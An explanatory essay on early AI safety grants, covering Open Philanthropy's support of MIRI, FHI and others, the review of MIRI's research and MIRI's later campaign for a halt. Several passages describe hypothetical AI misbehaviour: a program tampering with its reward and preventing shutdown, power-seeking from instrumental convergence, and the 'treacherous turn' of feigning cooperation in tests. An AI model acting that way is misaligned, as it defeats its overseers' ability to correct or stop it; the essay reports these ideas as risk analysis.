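# What the landmark early AI safety grants achieved

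## The early funders, the grants and how to judge them

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Companies, universities and governments now fund it, but they spent very little on it between about 2005 and 2019, when a handful of private donors paid for much of the early work. These donors funded research institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, a research competition, individual professors and a Washington think tank. One grant came with a seat on the board of an AI laboratory. People in the field still disagree about how much good the money did, which varied from grant to grant.

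### The field before 2019

Open Philanthropy was new to the subject in 2015, when it published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that described two main dangers. Governments or other groups might use AI as a weapon or a tool of social control, or people might build a very capable system whose goals differ from their own. On the second danger, the survey drew on *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's example, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The AI follows its instructions exactly, but they leave out everything else that people value.

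A year later, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave a more technical version in his post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He described a program that learns to maximise a reward signal, as one of DeepMind's systems did with the score in Atari games. A more capable program, acting in the real world, could earn the maximum reward by tampering with the signal and preventing anyone from switching the program off. Tests might not reveal the problem, because the program might find this strategy only after deployment. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative AI", by which he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

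He did not think that these risks applied to the systems of 2016, so donors were funding work on a future problem. The 2015 survey had already raised the obvious objection that, if the largest risks were decades away, later researchers would understand them better and might make the early work redundant. It answered that a mature research effort takes years to grow and should exist before anyone needs it. This explains why so many of the grants went to field-building, which aims to increase the number, skill and standing of the people in a research area.

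The field was tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. In 2014 nearly all of it went through two organisations, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. At the end of 2016 MIRI still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had three or four full-time researchers on safety. The spending estimates are rough, though even a large error would leave the field very small. They leave out mainstream computer science that might have proved relevant, and they rely on a guess that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year.

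Many people wanted the money. A single competition in 2015 drew about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, according to Open Philanthropy, though not all of the proposals necessarily deserved support.

### Who paid

The earliest large gift came from James Martin, who was known for bringing computer science to business and government. In June 2005 he gave Oxford University £60 million to create an interdisciplinary research school. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) gave global warming and shorter working hours as examples of what the school would study, and AI was not its main concern. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) recorded that the school funded FHI from its founding in 2005 until 2015. In hindsight, Martin's gift therefore counts as an AI safety grant, but only partly.

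Two technology investors supported MIRI in its early years, when it was called the Singularity Institute. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, appears to have stopped giving in the area before 2016, judging by Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major MIRI donor and later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute near Boston. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 for a research competition, then turned his attention and money to OpenAI, an AI laboratory founded as a nonprofit that year. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research of all kinds, funded a second centre at Cambridge.

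Open Philanthropy came later and gave more. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Its staff had talked with MIRI since 2011 but made AI a priority only in 2016. That year *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a press article, put its total giving on AI at around $7.5 million. Karnofsky knew of no private funder other than Musk working on a similar scale.

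| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford University, for the school that first housed FHI | James Martin | June 2005 | £60m | Interdisciplinary research on future threats and opportunities |
| MIRI | Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and others | From the mid-2000s | Many separate gifts | Research to make smarter-than-human AI beneficial |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Jaan Tallinn and others | From 2012 | Many separate gifts | Study and reduction of risks of human extinction |
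| Future of Life Institute, research competition | Elon Musk; Open Philanthropy | 2015 | $10m; $1.186m | Research to keep AI safe, ethical and beneficial |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust | December 2015 | £10m | Study of the opportunities and challenges of AI |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | August 2016 | About $5.6m | Launch of an academic centre for AI safety |
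| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | 2016 onwards | $500,000, then larger grants | Technical research to reduce risks from advanced AI |
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | March 2017 | $30m over three years | A partnership, with a board seat and a role in safety and governance |
| Machine learning professors and students | Open Philanthropy | Mainly from 2017 | Many separate grants | Safety research, and more people able to do it |
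| FHI, Oxford | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | October 2018 | Up to £13.3m | Research on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity; scholarships |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Open Philanthropy | January 2019 | $55m over five years | Launch of a think tank to advise policymakers on technology and security |

The grants varied greatly in size. Those to OpenAI and Georgetown totaled $85 million, about thirteen times what the whole field had spent in 2016, so any judgment of Open Philanthropy's early record in AI depends heavily on those two grants.

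### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy did not expect most of its riskier grants to work. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the possible gain was large enough. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His examples of past hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

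The essay, which Open Philanthropy published on its website, makes the idea exact with a pair of grants of $1 million each. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value, which is the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is the same for both:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented.

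A funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between a safe grant and a risky one with the same expected value. Karnofsky thought the best opportunities would more often be risky, because other funders would already have found most of the safe ones. He therefore thought that a funder in search of hits should not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or expect to justify every decision fully in writing. He also declined to put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, because the people best placed to spot a neglected idea would often be friends of those working on it. Rather than exclude such people, he preferred to disclose the conflicts and deliberately seek opposing views.

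This policy is hard to check from outside because a run of failures is expected under it. Within months, Wildeford raised this problem in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016) and offered $1,500 to anyone who would study how often such grants succeed. Karnofsky conceded a risk of survivorship bias in his historical cases, and noted that he had picked them for the size of their effects, regardless of whether those effects were good. The funder has since become somewhat more cautious. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, its current statement of the policy, adds that failed high-risk bets can have real costs and that the funder's own estimates are probably too optimistic.

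### Four questions for every grant

A grant can be judged against what the funder said it was buying, which is often not the obvious thing. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that its case for the OpenAI grant rested more on the partnership, particularly the chance to influence the laboratory's approach to safety, than on the work that $30 million would pay for, so a list of OpenAI's research papers would be the wrong test. Good Ventures announced the $500,000 for MIRI "despite strong reservations" about the institute's research, in light of other considerations, and later reported a further $2,652,500 over two years. Much of the money in the table was general support, which a recipient may spend on anything within its mission, so there is no promised product to compare with the result.

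The question of *what happened* covers papers, people trained, policies changed and institutions that survived or closed. For most of the grants, it is the easiest question to answer and the one defenders and critics disagree about least.

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy tried to make this impact large by reading the applications first and adding money only if good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. A grant's effect is usually harder to separate from other causes. When MIRI (2016) announced its grant, it expected the money to help double its research team, but it also cited a recent $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson and assumed continued support from other donors. Each donor could claim credit for the new researchers, and there are formal methods for dividing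 such credit. A grant may also bring forward by two years something that would have happened anyway, which is worth less than creating it but may still be valuable.

*What harm did it do?* Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good. He worried that publicity about AI risk would lead to crude media coverage and then to premature regulation, and that weak research would make machine learning experts take the subject less seriously. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* repeated the worry about regulation when it explained the 2019 grant. Neither Karnofsky's 2016 examples of harm nor his closing list of reservations included the possibility that safety money might speed up the development of powerful AI. Critics later made this their main charge, and it applies most strongly to the OpenAI grant.

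These answers let us sort the grants roughly into hits, misses and harms. A hit caused benefits far greater than its cost, a miss had little effect, and a harm probably left the world worse off.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Funders can make a good decision and still get a bad result, or the reverse. Suppose ten funders each make Karnofsky's risky $1 million grant. About nine of them will achieve nothing, although all ten made the same reasonable choice. Now suppose another funder spends $1 million on a project with a 1% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. That is a poor use of the money, because the expected value is only 50 deaths prevented, a tenth of what the safe grant offers. But if the project succeeds, its funder will look wiser than the nine whose grants failed.

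The same arithmetic limits what a short list of grants can prove. If a better funder's grants each have a 10% chance of becoming a hit and a worse funder's each have a 1% chance, then ten independent grants will all fail about 35% of the time for the better funder (0.9 to the tenth power) and about 90% of the time for the worse one. Ten failures are weak evidence of a worse funder, because they are less than three times as likely under that funder. At least one hit is stronger evidence of a better funder, because it is nearly seven times as likely under that one. The real grants were not independent, however. Several relied on advice from the same few people and on one picture of where AI was heading, so they could easily succeed or fail together.

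It makes sense to judge the decision to make a grant by what the funder knew or could have found out at the time, and to judge the outcome separately.

Both judgements depend mostly on documents that funders and recipients wrote themselves. Staff at OpenAI and the Georgetown centre reviewed Open Philanthropy's pages about their grants before publication, and Future of Life Institute staff did the same for Open Philanthropy's (2017) review of the 2015 competition. Since August 2017 Open Philanthropy has not written publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funds, so outsiders lack some of the information they need to judge its independence.

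Funders have reasons to present their past work favorably. Coefficient Giving (2025) claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" in an announcement that also invited new donors to get in touch. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), called the early investments in field-building "very prescient" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, but also admitted disappointment with the returns on past spending on technical safety research. The admission deserves more weight than the praise because the funder had little to gain by making it.

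## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

### Before Open Philanthropy

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For about a decade, its staff, including its best-known member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, mainly tried to persuade people that advanced AI could be dangerous. They published essays and co-hosted the Singularity Summit, a conference through which DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel. In 2013 the institute adopted its current name and shifted its focus to mathematical research.

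Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were early donors, but by 2015 MIRI relied mostly on donations from many individuals. According to Open Philanthropy, it took in about $1.6 million that year and spent $1.65 million, and in 2016 it had more than a year's spending in reserve. MIRI could therefore have kept its existing staff without a large grant, and more money would mainly have paid for growth. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said that $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves would free him from extra fundraising. A budget of that size would pay for nine core researchers and supporting staff.

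Most of them would work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoning agent should work. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that the aim was to clear up confusion about ideas such as "alignment", so that the people who eventually built powerful AI could see the problem clearly. He did not expect the mathematics to lead directly to a method for building a safe machine. He cited Yudkowsky's analogy of people trying to land on the Moon before they understand calculus or Newton's laws. Better engines would not be enough, because they could not yet work out where to point the rocket.

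### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy's staff found this work hard to judge because it often fell outside established academic fields and few people clearly had the background to assess it. They asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves.

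Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) split up the four written papers so that two of them read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI, reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

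Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers found the institute's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on proof-checking software by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisors thought the five results together were like one to three years' output from an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor, and that a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

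The advisors also doubted that the work mattered much for safety, even if it succeeded. They agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The comparison with a student may have been a little unfair. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. The advisors were also not neutral about research directions. As MIRI noted, all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a different agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning. But the outside reviews were generally negative too.

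Before the review, MIRI's staff told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. If the staff were right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, because good and bad work would have received much the same response. But outsiders would then also have no quick way to find out that the research is good, and Dewey's 100 hours had not been enough to convince him. After the review, MIRI conceded that its explanations might have been weak. It also said, and others could check, that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to logical induction, which MIRI considered a more significant result.

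Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but settled on $500,000 for one year. Its advisors and staff agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early and detailed writing, from 2001 onwards, on the problem of giving a machine the right values. Open Philanthropy also hoped that MIRI would bring more researchers into the field and keep looking for flaws in approaches that others took for granted. It counted part of the money as thanks for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

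Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI safety, or afraid of being associated with it. It also wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

### Logical induction

The result that changed Open Philanthropy's mind concerns a gap in ordinary probability theory. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, as 1 + 1 = 2 does. Probability theory requires a reasoner to give every logical consequence of a statement at least as high a probability as the statement itself. If φ is true, a perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, and if φ is false, equally sure that it is false. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly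 give φ a probability of 10%, but the theory does not allow this.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed treating a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner gives each statement φ a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1. A price of 50 cents means that the reasoner considers the statement 50% likely and will buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-proving program adds to a list of proven statements. The reasoner aims to set good prices long before the proofs arrive.

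Other programs, called traders, buy and sell based on each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed bound. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

This one condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. For example, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, sketched a proof that the price of each statement must eventually settle down. Suppose that the price of φ instead kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share whenever the price fell to 40 cents and sell it whenever the price rose to 60, making 20 cents each time. It would never hold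 more than one share, so the most it could lose on an unsold share is 40 cents. After k completed rounds, its holdings would be worth at least

0.20k − 0.40 dollars,

whether φ is true or false. That amount never falls below −40 cents and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor's prices therefore cannot swing in this way.

The same reasoning applies to the digits of π. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents, for ever larger n. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sold these shares would collect 15 cents for each and pay out 10 cents on average. To avoid being exploited, the reasoner has to bring its price ever closer to 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better.

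Garrabrant and colleagues listed twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. They also proved that such a reasoner exists, by constructing an algorithm. In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the work a major paper and explained it as a market in "mathematical truth futures".

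However, the algorithm wastes computing power, does not select which questions to work on, and may take an extremely long time to reach good prices. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### The larger grants

In 2017 a machine learning researcher sent Open Philanthropy a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) does not name the researcher but explains why the review mattered so much. The researcher cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. That October it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, sooner than it had planned to reconsider its support.

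Open Philanthropy raised its grant from $500,000 a year to $1.25 million partly because of one review, which seems a slim reason. It acknowledged that it would not normally give a comparable sum on this basis alone. Most of its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical, but it thought there was now a more robust case for a "nontrivial chance" that the research was extremely valuable. Hits-based giving funds work on such chances, and by that standard the decision was reasonable. Open Philanthropy had also made other AI grants in the meantime, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

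The 2016 reviewers had questioned both whether MIRI's researchers were able mathematicians and whether their mathematics would make an AI system safer. Praise for logical induction was good evidence of the researchers' ability, but it provided much less evidence about safety, which was a weak point in the reasoning.

| Year | General support from Open Philanthropy | Share of MIRI's finances |
|---|---|---|
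| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Added a quarter to a third to expected income |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Part of a plan to cover about half of the annual budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Supplement to the 2017 grant |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | With money left from 2019, about 60% of the predicted budget for 2020–21 |

These four grants total $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy explained the two later ones much more briefly. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The committee advised on grants connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020.

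MIRI (2020) announced that $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came through a partnership with a new donor, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership. Its update to Karnofsky (2019), *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, states that none of Delo's money arrived and that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had paid for everything.

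The 2020 grant is the hardest to defend, given what Open Philanthropy could have known at the time. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked for a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that the research was useful. The reasons it gave in 2019 and 2020 included no such case, although MIRI was now receiving several times as much money. By then MIRI was also keeping most of its new research private.

### What came of the research

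MIRI began that private programme in 2017. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts millions of numbers in small steps to reduce errors, and the resulting networks are very hard to understand. According to Nate Soares, MIRI doubted that anyone could reliably align a powerful system built this way, even with major progress in making such systems more robust. It therefore looked for a different foundation for AI, one that people could understand and steer from the beginning. Its staff wrote experimental software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and MIRI now wanted engineers as well as mathematicians. By early 2020 it had about 20 researchers, up from seven at the end of 2016.

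Outsiders could not follow the progress of this ambitious idea. Under its new policy, MIRI would not publish technical details by default. Soares expected most people outside MIRI to see no practical interest in the work, because its results were mainly gains in understanding.

In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main project. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. The work had also gone too slowly, given how soon he thought powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

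MIRI had admitted a year earlier that the concrete results were disappointing, so the failure was not a complete surprise. MIRI deserves credit for its frankness, since few grant recipients describe their main project this way while they still depend on donors. Open Philanthropy had provided about two-thirds of MIRI's income that year.

MIRI still published some research. In 2020 its researchers released Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. They also released infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses is exactly true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published a revised version of a paper on approximation algorithms in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. It appears to have developed from one of the drafts the reviewers had disagreed about in 2016.

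In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an appeal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and thought that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee gave no example of anyone using those ideas to make an AI system safer. MIRI (2025) didn't claim one in the appeal either, although a practical success would have been an obvious thing to mention.

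MIRI's influence on vocabulary is easier to find. Nate Soares listed early work on *corrigibility* among MIRI's contributions. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, and researchers now use the word when they discuss language models. The term has some value, since people need names for problems before they can divide up the work, but it falls far short of the "deconfusion" that MIRI had hoped for.

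MIRI's money may have done more for current systems through work outside agent foundations. MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger spent much of 2020 comparing eleven proposals for making advanced AI safe that relied on roughly the methods companies already used. He also mentored newcomers, including Mark Xu, who asked whether ordinary training could produce a system that only pretends to share its designers' goals. Other researchers have since tested language models for that kind of deception. Because the grants were general support, they could pay for such work even though it had little to do with MIRI's original mathematical agenda.

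The advisors' 2016 forecast runs until 2036, so only half of its period has passed. It was conditional on deep learning leading to transformative AI, which looks much more likely now than it did then. In 2026 MIRI itself drew policymakers' attention to an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry without human help. Nobody can yet be sure that such systems will prove transformative, but deep learning has advanced far enough to test whether agent foundations helps much with it, and so far the advisors have been right.

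MIRI's defenders can fairly reply that MIRI was looking for an alternative to deep learning because it, too, thought its mathematics could do little to make an ordinary neural network safe. But it found no such alternative, so the research also failed by its own standard. This does not show that the advisors' preferred research succeeded.

The technical research funded by the later grants was probably not worth the money. The 2016 grant is less clear-cut, because it was small and partly rewarded what MIRI had already done.

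### The turn to public warning

After the failure, MIRI gave up on finding a technical solution in time. MIRI (2024) reported that it reduced its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved towards public communication and governance in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment and relatively more hopeful about governments. They now wanted an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, stated the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. The agent foundations team left in the summer of 2024 to continue as independent researchers.

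In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because companies train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, nobody can reliably choose what a system will end up pursuing. In their view, a system much more intelligent than people would very probably pursue something other than human welfare, and people could not stop it. They conclude that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

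The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI, which did not say how many copies were sold. MIRI does not expect to profit from the book, which has cost far more to produce and promote than it has brought in. Its supporters included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Interviews with the two writers drew millions of views.

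MIRI acknowledged that some journalists called the book essential reading while others dismissed it. A critic commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quoted at length from Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk Magazine*. Collier found the book more accessible than the pair's earlier writing but less coherent. She mainly objected that Yudkowsky had formed his views around 2008, when he imagined that people would write AI programs by hand, and had reached the same conclusions about neural networks, which work quite differently. She also argued that systems trained on human writing might absorb human values.

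A MIRI employee replied in the same discussion that the argument had never depended on a particular kind of AI. On this view, any system powerful enough to do what people want from it would be extremely hard to aim at the right goal, and neural networks make the problem worse because nobody understands them in detail. Another participant thought this defended a weaker claim than the one in the book's title. Powerful AI could be hard to make safe without killing everyone, so the title's claim requires a closer argument about how real systems behave. That objection seems right about what the book has to prove, but it does not show that MIRI is wrong.

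MIRI's policy staff helped write a draft treaty, which MIRI put online with the book, and later expanded it into a draft international agreement to stop the race towards superintelligence. They also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI did not claim that any of this had changed a law, and thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

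In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a target of $6 million, and raised $3.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that $1.8 million came from about 350 donors and $1.6 million was matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Tallinn. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz's donation alone was more than the roughly $8 million MIRI expected to spend that year.

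Some potential donors wanted a better account of what earlier donations had paid for. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, with at least a rough description of projects it considered too dangerous to publish. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual projects without fully justifying each one, and that people who wanted to buy a specific product should give it less. The employee also called a research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. This describes high-risk philanthropy honestly, but it gives donors little to rely on except trust in the people involved.

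### Can a grant for mathematics take credit for a book?

There is a reasonable case for giving Open Philanthropy some credit. Its grants were general support, so MIRI was free to change course. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had given weight to the chance that MIRI would do good in ways that were hard to foresee, as it had before. MIRI also wrote that it needed no fundraiser for six years because of generous support in 2020 and 2021. Those six years include the whole period in which it abandoned one strategy and developed another.

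Even the failed research may have helped. Yudkowsky and Soares could argue for a halt partly because they had spent years looking for a technical solution without finding one. Someone who accepts their conclusion might say that the grants paid for a negative result, which MIRI then acted on. A sceptic would answer that MIRI may have learned little, because it was already pessimistic about other people's approaches before its own project failed.

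The grants deserve only a modest share of the credit, however. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and somewhere between $35 million and $44 million in total. Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants came to $10.4 million, or roughly 24% to 30% of that total, and other donors paid for most of the rest. MIRI might also have survived without the grants, since it had existed for 16 years before the first one, and Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for nearly all of that time. A smaller MIRI might well have published a similar book, but with less money to promote it and fewer people to work on a treaty.

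Whatever Open Philanthropy's share of responsibility for the book, it covers the bad effects as well as the good. The grants will look much better than the research alone would justify if the book helps bring about a sensible international agreement, and worse if it discredits the subject among officials and researchers. Open Philanthropy feared in 2016 that MIRI's manner might discredit the subject in this way. Moskovitz's $10 million is easier to judge, because he gave it after MIRI had changed its strategy and published the book.

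## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. It started with enough money for three years and lasted 19. Much of its best-known work dates from before 2017, when it had a small staff and modest funding from a few donors. Open Philanthropy then offered it more money than it had ever had, but within about two years Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring.

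### The money

Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006 and stayed until the end, wrote the institute's final report. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, listed these main sources of income:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–12 | £1.3m |
| The same school, for work on future technology | 2012–14 | £1.2m |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–16 | £0.9m |
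| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute competition | 2015 | $1.8m |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m |

The first four rows total a little over £4 million, or less than £400,000 a year. Martin's school provided 60% of that, a small part of what he gave Oxford.

In its early years FHI employed only three researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes accepted funding to work on topics they thought less important. Amlin, for example, wanted to know whether insurers that all relied on the same catastrophe models might all go wrong at once. The collaboration produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015, but Sandberg admitted that the subject was not a natural fit for the institute.

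Open Philanthropy made eight grants to FHI, worth about $20.4 million in total, and the 2018 award accounted for 60% of that. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the award could have reached £13.4 million over three years, but the last part depended on successful hiring. Open Philanthropy committed $12.25 million, or roughly £9.4 million at about $1.30 to the pound, so it seems to have held back around £4 million.

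The largest parts of the award were for a training programme and for researchers in biosecurity and AI governance, so the grant is most fairly judged by whether FHI hired and trained people.

Nick Beckstead investigated the award for Open Philanthropy. He had co-written at least two FHI reports in 2014, so he knew the institute well but was not a neutral judge of it. Karnofsky had said that a funder seeking hits should tolerate this kind of conflict.

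### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew until it became the book's main subject, and he published the book in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. The title refers to any intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field.

Bostrom had set out the two central claims in a 2012 paper. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant skill at working out how to achieve things. A machine could therefore become extremely good at prediction and planning while its only goal was still to make paperclips.

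*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals call for some of the same steps. A machine that calculates digits of π and one that searches for a cure for a disease would both do better with more computers and money, and both would fail if someone switched them off or changed their goals. A sufficiently capable planner would therefore have reason to gather power and stop people from switching it off, whatever its goal and even without malice.

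Bostrom argued that such a machine's good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of its real goal. While the machine is weak, its best plan may be to cooperate, because people would otherwise correct or delete it. It would act on its real goal only once nobody could stop it, a change he called the *treacherous turn*. If one machine got far enough ahead of every rival, its goal could determine the future.

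Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the two claims than they support. The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible, and the dangerous ones might be hard to build by accident. Instrumental convergence matters most for systems that plan far ahead and pursue a goal with few limits.

Eric Drexler, an engineer and FHI researcher, pressed this second point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that companies would often have little need for a machine with goals of its own, and could get most of the benefits from a collection of specialised services. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made a related criticism in an interview for the journalist Tom Ough's book *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). Baum said the paperclip style of forecast looks outmoded, because AI seems to be heading towards many systems instead of one that takes over the world.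 But he thought it harsh to call this a mistake, and allowed that the technology might still develop as Bostrom described.

The evidence so far is mixed. Several companies have built powerful systems at about the same time, which fits Baum's picture. They also sell systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and Bostrom's argument applies better to these than to Drexler's narrow services.

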